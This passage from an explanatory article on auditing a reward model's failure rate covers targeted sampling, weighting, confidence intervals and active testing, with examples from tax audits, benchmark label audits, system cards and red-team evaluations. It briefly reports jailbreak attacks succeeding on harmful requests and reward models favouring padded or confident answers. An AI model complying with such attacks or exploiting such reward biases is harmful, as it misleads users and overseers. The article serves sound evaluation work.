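Suppose g is correct for every pair and π is proportional to gᵃ. The estimate is then most precise when a = 1/2, which means sampling in proportion to the square root of g rather than g itself. This is because the variance depends on the sum of gᵃ over the pool multiplied by the sum of g¹⁻ᵃ, and that product is smallest at a = 1/2. Swapping a for 1 − a leaves the product unchanged, so sampling in proportion to g (a = 1) is exactly as precise as ignoring g (a = 0).

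| Exponent a | Expected failures in 400 labels | Standard error in points |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 (random) | 22 | 1.14 |
| 0.5 (square-root rule) | 43 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 78 | 1.14 |
| 1.5 | 111 | 1.79 |
| 2 | 132 | 3.28 |

Between 0.5 and 1, the auditor gives up some precision to find more failures, but still does at least as well as random sampling on both. Above 1, precision falls quickly.

Pinterest's production system has a similar exponent. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the company estimates the share of each day's views that go to content violating a given policy. In its usual form, the sampling weight of an item is

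weight = views × (risk score^γ + ε)

A language model labels the sampled items, and the company checks the model against human experts. With γ = 1, the share of violating items in the sample was 6 to 11.4 times as high as with sampling by views alone, depending on the policy area.

Dobi and colleagues also varied γ in a simulation with 300,000 items and 10,000 labels. Raising it from 0 to 1 made the confidence interval about 46% narrower, and raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%. At γ = 4, violations made up 20% of the sample, compared with 1.9% at γ = 1, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide. An auditor who chose γ only by the number of violations found would have picked the worst setting for the estimate. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest exponent that finds enough violations. That exponent need not be 0.5, because a risk score isn't necessarily a probability.

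### A floor under the selection probabilities

The constant ε in Pinterest's formula keeps every item's chance of selection above zero, even if its risk score is tiny. Without such a floor, a few labels can dominate the estimate. Suppose a smooth rule gives one pair in the worked example a selection probability of 0.1%. Its weight is 1,000, so if it is a failure, it adds 10 percentage points to the estimated rate. With a floor of 1%, no weight can exceed 100, and no single failure can add more than one point.

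A floor of 1% across the whole pool uses 100 of the 400 labels, but it limits the damage when the score is wrong, because pairs the score rates as safe still get some labels.

### When the largest stratum yields no failures

The standard errors above use the true failure rates, but an auditor has to estimate those rates from the sample. The estimate can be badly wrong in the largest stratum. If 2% of the unanimous pairs are failures, a labeled sample of 100 has a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of containing none.

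Suppose this happens in the mixed design, and the other two groups turn out as expected. The estimate is (0 + 180 + 200)/10,000, or 3.8%. The usual formula also gives the unanimous pairs a variance of zero, because 0 × (1 − 0) is zero, so missing the failures that most affect the estimate makes it look more precise. The standard error shrinks to 0.52 points, and the 95% interval runs from 2.8% to 4.8%, which misses the true rate of 5.4%.

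Liu found the same problem in a small example. When a sample of 1,000 contained no violations from the low-risk group, the calculated standard error was on average 40% too small. Targeted sampling makes such samples more likely because it assigns fewer labels to the low-risk group. In a larger simulation resembling YouTube's data, ordinary intervals performed poorly until the sample reached about 100,000 videos, far more than experts could label in any audit.

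A Wilson interval helps because it includes the true rates that would make the observed count unsurprising. For no failures in 100 labels, the 95% Wilson interval is 0% to 3.7% rather than 0% to 0%. The stratified Wilson method combines narrower intervals from each stratum, because adding up the 95% limits of all three would be too cautious, allowing for bad luck in every stratum at once. For the unlucky sample above, one version gives roughly 3% to 7%, which contains the true rate. Liu found that this method worked well for YouTube, although its intervals were slightly wider than necessary.

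The auditor can also set a minimum number of labels for the largest stratum. A 95% chance of finding at least one failure there requires 149 labels if the stratum's failure rate is 2% and 299 if it's 1%. At a 2% rate, the auditor would find no failures about 4% of the time with the compromise design's 160 labels and less than 1% of the time with Neyman allocation's 242.

Having fewer strata also helps, because each gets more labels. Liu cites textbook advice to use no more than about five to ten, and suggests merging strata in which nobody has found a positive case.

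### What the effective sample size leaves out

Pinterest's dashboards show the effective sample size, which warns when a few heavy weights dominate the estimate. Kish's formula for it is

effective sample size = (Σ weight)² / Σ weight²

The 400 labels in the mixed design have an effective sample size of 151 by Kish's formula, but the estimate is as precise as one from about 336 random labels. The formula understates the precision here because it assumes that failures are unrelated to the weights, whereas a targeted search gives most failures small weights. It works better as a warning that a handful of pairs determine the result, as they do when 400 labels have an effective sample size of 10.

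The effective sample size can also fail to reflect a loss of precision. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk score less accurate in their simulation, the confidence interval became 63% wider because the sample contained fewer violations, but the effective sample size barely changed. An auditor should therefore also check the number of failures in each stratum.

Neither number reveals wrong labels, which do the most harm where failures are rare. If a labeller finds a share r of true failures and wrongly reports a failure on a share f of other pairs, the measured rate is

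measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Suppose experts catch every failure among the unanimous pairs but wrongly report one on 1% of the rest. The measured rate in that stratum rises from 2% to almost 3%, and the estimate for the whole pool rises from 5.4% to about 6.2%. If r and f are known, the auditor can reverse the formula:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

The auditor can estimate r and f by sending a random subsample of the labelled pairs, including those without a reported failure, for a more careful second review.

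### Letting earlier labels guide later ones

So far the auditor has fixed every selection probability before the first label. Adjusting the probabilities as labels come in would be more efficient. If early labels show that the reward model fails on tax questions, the auditor could send more tax questions to the experts.

A pair's overall chance of selection then depends on the verdicts on other pairs, which makes it hard to calculate. The auditor knows the chance of picking the pair at each step that happened, but not what the chances would have been after different verdicts. Pooling the labels within each stratum isn't safe either. If a stratum happens to show no failures early on and gets fewer labels as a result, later labels are less likely to correct the low early estimate.

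*Active Testing*, by Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), addresses this with the levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE. It needs only the probability of each choice at the moment the auditor made it. Suppose the auditor labels M of the N pairs, and let q be the probability of choosing the m-th pair from those still unlabelled. With y as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise,

LURE estimate = (1/M) × Σ v × y, summed over the labelled pairs

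v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1 / ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

If every remaining pair has the same chance of selection, the last bracket is zero and v is 1, so LURE gives the ordinary average. In the worked example, a pair four times as likely to be picked as under a random draw gets a weight of 0.28 at the first step and 0.25 at the last. If the auditor labels the whole pool, every weight is 1 and the estimate is exact. If the auditor labels only part of it, LURE is unbiased however the auditor uses the earlier verdicts, provided every remaining pair has some chance of selection at every step.

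Kossen and colleagues choose pairs with a surrogate, a second model that predicts the labels. They sample pairs in proportion to the loss that the surrogate predicts, which for a yes-or-no failure means in proportion to g. This finds many more failures than random sampling, but the table of exponents shows that the estimate is no more precise, even if the surrogate's probabilities are right.

*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the root-mean-square loss, which gives the square-root rule for a yes-or-no failure. It also subtracts a prediction of each loss, much like the difference estimator, and mixes a little random selection into every choice so that no item's chance of being chosen reaches zero. On regression and image-classification tasks, its confidence intervals reached the intended coverage with fewer labels than those of existing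 methods. The proof for these intervals applies to large samples, so an auditor with 400 labels still has to worry about a stratum without failures.

### How many labels these methods save

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) reduced the computation active testing needs enough to make it practical for language models. Its surrogate model learns from a few labelled examples in its prompt, needs no retraining, and can be a tenth the size of the model under test. On four text-classification datasets with up to 400 labels, active testing typically reduced the estimation error by 32% compared with random sampling. Those tests measured a loss that grows with the model's confidence in a wrong answer, so there was more to gain from choosing which examples to label than there is when simply counting failures.

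In one case, active testing did worse than random sampling. Berrada and colleagues examined 45 examples whose recorded labels had a very low probability under the model, and found that 75% of those labels were wrong. Removing such examples, with a somewhat looser cut-off, solved the problem. Wrong labels on heavily weighted unanimous pairs could cause the same problem in a reward-model audit.

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), reports less success with LURE, which was no better than random sampling on any of four benchmarks when language models wrote out their answers instead of picking a category. The researchers attribute this to LURE's individual weights. A question receives a very large weight if the surrogate is confident about it but the tested model gets it wrong.

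Instead, the researchers had a smaller model answer each question ten times and sorted the questions into five strata by how much the answers varied in meaning. They then used Neyman's formula, but gave each stratum at least one label and, to keep the allocation from following a noisy signal too closely, added 0.75 to the square root. In the worked example, this cautious rule would allocate about 305, 69 and 26 labels and give a standard error of 0.99 points.

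The method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same precision. On a cleaned-up test of academic knowledge, 144 labels gave the same precision as 200 randomly sampled ones. Exact Neyman allocation would save 33% in the worked example, so the invented pool overstates the savings somewhat, but not greatly. Five strata worked better than two, three or eight. For an audit with a few hundred labels, stratified sampling looks safer, because an error in the surrogate's prediction for one pair can't give that pair an extreme weight.

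*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, by Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), also asks how many items a cheap judge should rate for each expert label. When the estimate uses the judge's ratings, the expert labels only have to correct the judge's errors. The best selection probability is therefore proportional to the judge's expected error rather than to the chance of a failure:

π = min(k × √u, 1)

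Here u is the judge's expected squared error on the item, and k depends on the two prices and the judge's accuracy. Items on which the judge is very unreliable always go to the expert.

If the auditor can't predict where the judge will err, every item should have the same chance of expert review:

π = √((judge's price / expert's price) × E / (V − E))

E is the judge's average squared error and V is the variance of the expert labels. Suppose an expert label costs 1,000 times as much as a judge's rating and the judge is wrong on 2% of pairs. At a failure rate of 5.4%, V is 5.1%, so experts should label about 2.5% of the pairs that the judge rates. If the judge is wrong on more than about 5.1% of pairs, the formula no longer applies and the auditor should pay only for expert labels. A judge that is 94% accurate exceeds that limit and is less accurate than a rule that never predicts a failure,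 which is right 94.6% of the time.

In a comparison of two chatbots, the active policy needed about 40% of the usual budget to estimate the win rate with a typical error of five points. However, a smaller model had learned to imitate the "expert", which was a set of ten ratings by a larger language model, so human experts may be harder to predict. The policy's settings could also be chosen using data from other chatbots. Without such data, the first 200 labels, which would be half the budget in the worked example, went to learning the settings, and the improvement was smaller. Choosing items individually often improved little on the best fixed rate, because the judge's estimates of its own uncertainty were poor.

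Past results can further reduce the expert work needed. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) uses records from earlier model evaluations to choose which questions to ask a new model. This method matched the interval width of random sampling with up to five times fewer questions. Someone auditing the tenth version of a reward model on a fixed pool might get a similar benefit, but the first audit has no such records.

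### Tax audits with the same two aims

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has to both find people who underpay their taxes and estimate how much tax goes unpaid. It has traditionally done these jobs separately, using a stratified random sample of about 15,000 returns a year for the estimate and targeted audits to collect money. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) tested whether one sample could do both.

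They used random-sample audits from 2006 to 2014 and treated them as a full population in which the audit result was known for every return. Each year a method could choose 600 returns from more than 10,000. Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, predicts how much tax is underreported on each return and groups returns with similar predictions. It draws more often from the high-risk groups, picks returns at random within each group, and weights the results by their selection probabilities. One setting controls how strongly it favours high-risk returns, and another, the "trim", sets a minimum chance of being sampled for every group.

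The table compares it with four alternatives. "Greedy" always audits the returns with the largest predicted underpayment. "Greedy plus random" replaces some of these with random picks, and its estimate comes either from a model's predictions or from the random picks alone. Bias and spread are percentages of the true average underpayment.

| Method | Unpaid tax found | Bias of estimate | Spread of estimate | Audits finding under $200 |
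|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fully random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Adaptive bins, more revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive bins, more precision | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Greedy plus random, estimate from random picks | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Greedy plus random, estimate from model | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Greedy, estimate from model | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |

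The more precise version of Adaptive Bin Sampling found 3.2 times as much unpaid tax as random audits and only 7% less than the greedy method, but its estimates varied 1.7 times as much as those from random audits. Estimating from the random picks alone gave the widest spread, for the same reason that the half-and-half design does badly in the worked example. That estimate is unbiased in theory but had a 4.3% bias, which Henderson and colleagues attribute to the very small number of random picks.

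Despite their bias, model-based estimates can be closer to the truth. When both bias and spread are counted, the model-based version of greedy plus random would typically miss by about 10%, compared with about 25% for the more precise adaptive bins. Henderson and colleagues still consider such estimates unacceptable for many public uses, because nothing guarantees that the bias will stay small. They could measure the bias only because they knew every answer, which a real tax agency or reward-model auditor doesn't. The difference estimator can use the model's predictions without accepting their bias, and Henderson and colleagues suggest that future work could use a model to reduce the spread.

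The IRS has since begun to use AI for both jobs. According to *Artificial Intelligence May Help IRS Close Tax Gap*, by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, AI models help select a representative sample of returns and identify returns that are likely to contain errors.

Even with a representative sample, an estimate misses the errors that examiners fail to notice. When the IRS adjusted for this, its estimate of tax lost to individual underreporting rose from $145 billion to $278 billion, and GAO noted that the IRS had not analysed the causes of the undetected part. A reward-model auditor with 400 labels may therefore do better to use some of them for second opinions on pairs already labelled than to use them all on new pairs.

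## How reports mix up the two goals, and how to write and read them

Even if an auditor divides the 400 labels well, the report can mislead readers by saying, "The reward model failed on 94 of the 400 pairs we tested." The count is correct for the mixed design, but most readers will conclude that the model fails 23.5% of the time, when the weighted estimate is 5.4%.

Published evaluations contain many numbers of this kind. The clearest example involving reward models is the discrepancy competition described earlier, where the average score is close to 50% however good the models are. The examples below involve chatbots, dataset labels and the automatic tests that grade code. Those tests are the most similar to reward models, because they also score another model's work.

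### Errors among flagged cases

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten well-known datasets for wrong labels. Software flagged suspicious labels, and five crowdworkers reviewed each flagged item. In the two largest datasets, they reviewed only a random sample of the flagged items. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers supported it. Averaged across the ten datasets, 51% of the flagged labels and at least 3.3% of all labels were wrong.

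The two percentages can rank datasets in opposite orders, as these four show.

| Dataset | Items | Flagged | Confirmed wrong | Share of flagged | Share of all items, at least |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 10,000 | 2,235 | 585 | 26% | 5.9% |
| ImageNet (images) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% | 5.8% |
| 20news (text) | 7,532 | 93 | 82 | 88% | 1.1% |
| AudioSet (audio) | 20,371 | 307 | 275 | 90% | 1.3% |

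The share of flagged labels that are wrong is over three times as high in 20news as in CIFAR-100, yet confirmed errors make up a much smaller share of the 20news dataset. The software flagged 22% of CIFAR-100 and only 1% of 20news, so the share of flagged labels that are wrong mostly reflects how readily the software flagged them.

The last column gives a lower bound on the error rate because nobody reviewed the unflagged labels. Dividing confirmed errors by the size of the whole set always gives a lower bound, provided the reviewers are right.

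OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) needs the same calculation. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems, each with tests that decide whether a solution passes. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems, mostly tests that reject correct solutions.

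That is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. The audit left out the other 362 problems, so based on its results alone, the share for the whole benchmark could be anywhere from 16.4% to 88.8%. The upper end is implausible, since three experts had approved every problem in 2024 and o3 regularly solved the other 362. But o3's success shows only that the tests accept some solutions. Tests that also accept wrong solutions would be easy to pass, so the problems that have them would mostly be among those the audit left out.

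The 59.4% figure does suit OpenAI's question. The best score had stalled at about 81%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures, so problems that models fail were the right ones to examine. But quoting the figure as the share of all SWE-bench Verified problems that are broken would be a mistake.

A follow-up, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, covers the 731 public tasks of a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents reviewed them and a researcher made the final judgment, finding 200 broken. In a separate review, engineers found 249 broken. Dividing by all 731 tasks, OpenAI gets 27.4% and 34.1%, and it estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

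This is the right denominator, since dividing by the flagged tasks would have given 70% and 87%. However, the estimate is based on counting all 445 unflagged tasks as sound, so "at least 27% to 34%" would describe the evidence better. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the problem the engineers named most often was tests that let incomplete solutions pass, so it's reasonable to worry about such tests in SWE-bench Verified too.

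### Tests made of hard cases

Evaluations of chatbots often start from difficult prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the safety report for one of its chat models, uses tests built around cases that existing models handled badly. OpenAI warns in the report that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic." For example, the model gave a disallowed response to 29.7% of the test prompts about gore, but that figure doesn't measure how often users see such a response.

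OpenAI adjusts the result of its gender-bias test to estimate bias in ordinary use. The test has over 600 prompts on which an older model, GPT-4o-mini, often gave stereotyped answers depending on whether the user's name was typically male or female. OpenAI says it chose prompts ten times as difficult as normal traffic, so it divides the measured bias by ten.

Dividing the failure rate on hard cases by a constant gives the rate for the whole pool only if the ratio between the two rates is known and stays the same from model to model. In the worked example, the reward model fails on 40% of strong conflicts and 5.4% of the pool, so the correct divisor is 7.4. Suppose a new version fixes half the failures in strong conflicts and nothing else, so that it fails on 20% of those pairs and 4.4% of the pool. Dividing 20% by the old 7.4 gives an estimate of 2.7%, half the original pool rate, although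 the actual rate fell by less than a fifth.

Some benchmarks select questions that models fail. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level questions, and its organisers rejected any question that a leading model could answer. The University of Sydney (2026) attributes the exam's low initial scores to this rule. Because the scores partly reflected the rule, they couldn't measure how often the models failed on expert questions in general.

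*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) instead collects 544 prompts that people find easy. The researchers derived them from questions that some model had got wrong, and favoured ones where a failure would be surprising. The five best models still answered correctly 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, since a question that one model gets wrong may be easy for another. The 2% to 4% they got wrong isn't their error rate on everyday questions, because the researchers didn't draw the prompts at random from everyday use.

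Kelly and colleagues' headline result is a stricter score, which requires a model to get all four related prompts in a family right. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this score. Four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time would all be right 89% of the time, so most of the drop comes from the scoring rule. The score is useful to someone who needs four correct answers in a row, but it can't be compared with ordinary accuracy.

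### Why the goals get mixed

The simplest reason reports mix up the two goals is that the same set of labels serves both. Once the experts have finished labeling, anyone can divide 94 by 400, but the weighted estimate needs the selection probabilities, which often nobody saved.

Missing records are common in related work. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined published success rates for attacks that get chatbots to comply with harmful requests. They had to run new experiments because the logs from earlier experiments weren't detailed enough to reanalyse. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reports a preliminary review of nine safety disclosures in which only one result gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of tests.

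What a test measures also changes as models improve. Once a model passes nearly every case, the test can't show further progress, so developers add harder cases. OpenAI introduced its current tests for this reason. The easiest source of hard cases is past failures, and each time developers add some, the test becomes less like ordinary use. If the test keeps its old name, readers may compare scores from before and after the change.

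Large rates also attract more attention than small ones, so "59% of audited problems are flawed" makes a better headline than "at least 16%". Organisers also have good reason to pay for failures. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the exam launched with a hackathon offering $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail. A contest like this finds failures efficiently, but the entries can't be used to estimate a failure rate because contestants have no reason to submit tasks that the models got right.

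### Tests built from a predecessor's failures

A test made of one model's failures makes the next model look better even if it fails just as often. Suppose the old and new reward models each fail on 540 of the 10,000 pairs, and 324 of those failures are shared. On a test made of the old model's 540 failures, the old model fails on all 540 pairs and the new one on only 324.

| Pairs in the test | Old model's failure rate | New model's failure rate |
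|---|---:|---:|
| Whole pool | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| The old model's 540 failures | 100% | 60% |
| The new model's 540 failures | 60% | 100% |

Reports usually use the middle row because the old model's failures are already recorded. A new model that failed on 7% of the pool would also look like a large improvement if it shared the same 324 failures.

Chatbot answers vary from run to run, which adds a further distortion. Suppose a chatbot has a 40% chance of failing on each of 1,000 prompts and a 1% chance on each of 9,000 others. One run produces about 490 failures. If the developer reruns the chatbot on those 490 prompts, it fails on only about 33% of them, because many of the first failures happened by chance.

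Rerunning the old model alongside the new one removes the effect of luck, but the new model keeps an advantage. Let p be the old model's chance of failing on a prompt and q the new model's. On prompts that the old model failed once, the expected rates are

old model, rerun = mean(p²) / mean(p)

new model = mean(p × q) / mean(p)

The means cover all the prompts from which the developer collected failures. Now suppose the new chatbot also has 1,000 weak prompts with the same chances of failure, but shares only 500 of them with the old chatbot. The old chatbot fails on 33% of the test and the new one on 17%, although they are equally good overall.

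This matters for one comparison in the GPT-5.5 Instant card. The new model made fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, on conversations that users of OpenAI's earlier models had flagged as wrong. Some of that gain could come from how OpenAI chose the conversations. But the new model also did better on prompts representative of fact-heavy conversations, so the claim of improvement doesn't depend on the flagged ones.

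The bias can also strengthen evidence that a new model is worse. GPT-5.5 Instant scored lower than GPT-5.3 Instant on six of the card's eight tests of disallowed content. The drops for gore, from 86.7% to 70.3%, and for sexual content, from 85.7% to 80.6%, were statistically significant. If GPT-5.3 Instant's failures helped supply the test cases, the new model did worse even though the comparison favoured it. If the cases came only from even older models, the direction of the bias is unclear.

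More recently, OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests from production and from adversarial testers. How much we can conclude from this about the two models depends on which model's failures were used to classify the requests as challenging.

Old failures are still worth keeping as a regression test, which checks that known faults stay fixed. To find out which model is better, the auditor needs fresh pairs drawn at random from the pool, or a random sample of the pairs that the two models rank differently.

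### What a failure proves, and what a clean sample proves

One confirmed failure proves that the reward model can fail in that way. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of adversarial testing an "existence proof". It needs no sampling plan, because the proof holds however the auditor found the pair, as long as the expert's verdict is right.

A random sample without failures gives an upper limit on the failure rate instead. If the rate is p, the chance that n random pairs contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

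upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three, and Kaur traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

| Random cases without a failure | Exact 95% upper limit | 3/n |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15.0% |
| 54 | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| 400 | 0.75% | 0.75% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.14% |

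The limits for 20 and 54 cases appear in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which tests an automated evaluation method. The method raised no false alarms on 20 components, and the paper concludes only that the false-alarm rate is below 13.9%. In our pool, an auditor could label 54 random pairs, find no failures and still be unable to rule out the true rate of 5.4%.

OpenAI could also have applied the rule to the 445 unflagged tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. If engineers had reviewed 60 of them at random and found no flaws, then by the rule at most about 5% of the unflagged tasks, or 22, would be broken. Those tasks would raise the estimate for the whole benchmark by no more than three percentage points, and reviewing the sample would have added about a fifth to the review work.

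The limit applies only to the pool the sample was drawn from. Finding no failures in a random sample of 100 strong conflicts would show that at most about 15 of those 500 pairs are failures, but it would show nothing about the other 9,500. Kaur likewise points out that finding no harmful answers to a set of test prompts puts no upper limit on the rate in real use, unless there is reason to think the prompts resemble real ones. In Kaur's measurements, prompts from two attack benchmarks were over three times as similar to each other as to real user queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, though, so the benchmarks could still resemble real attacks.

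The cases also need to be roughly independent. Suppose the 400 pairs come from 40 prompts, with ten pairs each, and outcomes within a prompt have a correlation of 0.1. Each set of ten pairs is then worth about 5.3 independent ones, by the formula used earlier for judges that share errors. The 400 pairs count as about 211, and the upper limit rises from 0.75% to roughly 1.4%. This correction is a rough guide, and Kaur recommends a model that accounts for the clusters directly.

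### How much an empty result is worth

Clean results are still useful evidence. A clean run of 520 independent prompts is strong evidence about common failures, though almost none about rare ones. Kaur calculates how strongly such a run favours a lower failure rate over one twice as high. It favours 0.5% over 1% by about 14 to 1, but 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1, because a model that fails 0.1% of the time would pass all 520 prompts in 59% of runs.

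OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. OpenAI added this caution six days after publication.

A targeted search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because its value depends on how good the search is. Kaur suggests trying the same search on a model known to have the problem. If the search reports a problem in 90% of bad models and 10% of acceptable ones, finding nothing favours "acceptable" by 9 to 1. If it instead reports a problem in 85% of acceptable models, the ratio drops to 1.5 to 1, even though it still finds the problem in 90% of bad models. The whole search counts as one trial, even if an expert writes a hundred prompts, because each prompt responds to the last answer and so the prompts aren't independent tests.

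A reward-model auditor can run a similar check by adding known failures, say 20, to the pool before the search. If the disagreement signals flag only 5 of them, finding no other failures is weak evidence that there are none. The auditor must remove the added failures before estimating the failure rate.

Auditors can also make rigorous use of labels from a search that changes direction as it goes. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that such a search can test whether a sizeable weak spot exists, though it can't measure average performance. In one experiment, they audited a system that extracts social information from clinical notes, looking for any group that made up at least 5% of cases and had accuracy below 83%.

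For our reward model, the matching claim to disprove is that no group of at least 500 pairs has a failure rate above 17%. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1, picks a group that looks weak, and labels a random pair from it. Suppose the auditor bets that the group's failure rate is 40%. The stake is then multiplied by

- 0.40 / 0.17 = 2.35 after a failure
- 0.60 / 0.83 = 0.72 otherwise

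If the claim is true, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor can therefore switch groups after any label and stop as soon as the stake reaches 20. On the strong conflicts, where the failure rate is 40%, this takes about 20 labels. The result shows that the reward model has a large weak spot, but it doesn't estimate how often the model fails overall.

Zhou and colleagues have a second test for passing a system, but a pass applies only to that auditor's search. In their simulations, auditors who sampled evenly across known groups often passed systems that had a weak spot. More capable auditors needed more labels to declare a pass, which is reasonable because it is more surprising when they find nothing.

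### Comparing rates from different audits

Two success rates can differ because the audits counted different things. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study in which one attack on a chatbot succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and another on 31%. The first attack had 392 tries at each request and the second had one. An attack with a 1% chance of working on each independent try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

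They then repeated harmful requests without any attack. With a setting that makes answers highly random, a Llama 2 chatbot complied with 83% of the requests at least once in 50 tries, close to the success rates of sophisticated attacks.

The same thing can happen in a reward-model audit that tests several pairs per prompt. If the reward model fails on 5.4% of pairs, the failures are independent, and each prompt has ten pairs, the model will fail at least once on 43% of prompts. Both numbers are correct, but a model will look eight times as bad if its report gives the per-prompt rate instead of the per-pair rate.

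The reverse problem occurs when a report gives only the number of prompts that produced a harmful response. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged harmful. The testers sampled five responses per prompt, so readers can't tell from this figure what share of responses were harmful. That share is closer to what users would experience.

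Grading mistakes can also make equal rates look different. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two chatbots each comply with half of the harmful requests, and a judge is 80% accurate on both. The judge more often mistakes refusal for compliance with one chatbot and compliance for refusal with the other, so the measured compliance rates are 60% and 46%. Two reward-model audits can differ in the same way if they use different experts or treat ties differently.

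### A model report for the worked example

A report on the 400 labels in the mixed design should start with the pool, giving the version of the reward model, the source of the prompts, the policy that wrote the responses and the date. It should also explain who the experts were and what happened when they couldn't decide. The summary could read: "We searched mainly among disputed pairs and found 94 failures. We estimate that the reward model fails on 5.4% of the pool (95% interval 3.6% to 8.8%)."

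The failure catalogue comes next. Its causes and checks are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Suspected cause | Typical failure | Check | Cases |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Prefers long answers | A padded answer beats a better short one | Cutting the padding reversed 35 of 42 rankings | 42 |
| Misses outdated figures | An answer with last year's tax threshold wins | Correcting the figure barely changed the score | 23 |
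| Prefers a confident tone | A guess beats an answer that admits doubt | Removing the doubt raised the score in 9 of 11 cases | 11 |
| Unknown | – | – | 18 |

The catalogue has no percentages of the pool, because the number of cases in it depends on where the auditor looked. It can also include failures from outside the random draw, such as generated responses or user complaints, as long as they are labelled with their origin and kept out of the rate table.

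| Group | Pairs in pool | Labelled at random | Failures | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All signals agree | 8,000 | 100 | 2 | 2% | 0.6–7.0% |
| Some conflict | 1,500 | 100 | 12 | 12% | 7–20% |
| Strong conflict | 500 | 200 | 80 | 40% | 33–47% |
| Whole pool, weighted | 10,000 | 400 | – | 5.4% | 3.6–8.8% |

The last row leaves out the total number of failures so that nobody divides it by 400. The interval for the whole pool uses the stratified Wilson method. If a developer will accept a failure rate of up to 8%, the estimate is below that limit but the upper end of the interval is above it, so the developer may need more labels from the unanimous pairs to decide.

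A report should put any estimate of how common a cause is with the rates. The bias towards long answers accounts for an estimated 130 failures, or 1.3% of the pool. None of those cases came from the sample of 100 unanimous pairs, but by the rule of three, up to 3% of all 8,000 unanimous pairs could still have the problem, which would add up to 240 failures. The report should therefore call the 1.3% uncertain.

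Finally, the auditor should publish a file with each labelled pair's identifier, group, selection probability and verdict, so that readers can recalculate the estimate. This goes further than Pinterest's dashboards, which show an effective sample size next to each estimate.

### Questions for readers

Someone reading another team's report can learn most of what matters by asking:

- Which pool does the rate describe, and how did the auditor choose cases from it?
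- Does the denominator include the whole pool or only flagged cases?
- Did every case have a chance of selection, and did the auditor record it?
- Whose failures went into the test, and is that model part of the comparison?
- Does one failure mean one response, one pair, or one prompt with several tries?
- If the audit found nothing, how many random cases did it include, or how often does the same search catch known failures?
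- Who decided what counted as a failure, and how often did they disagree?
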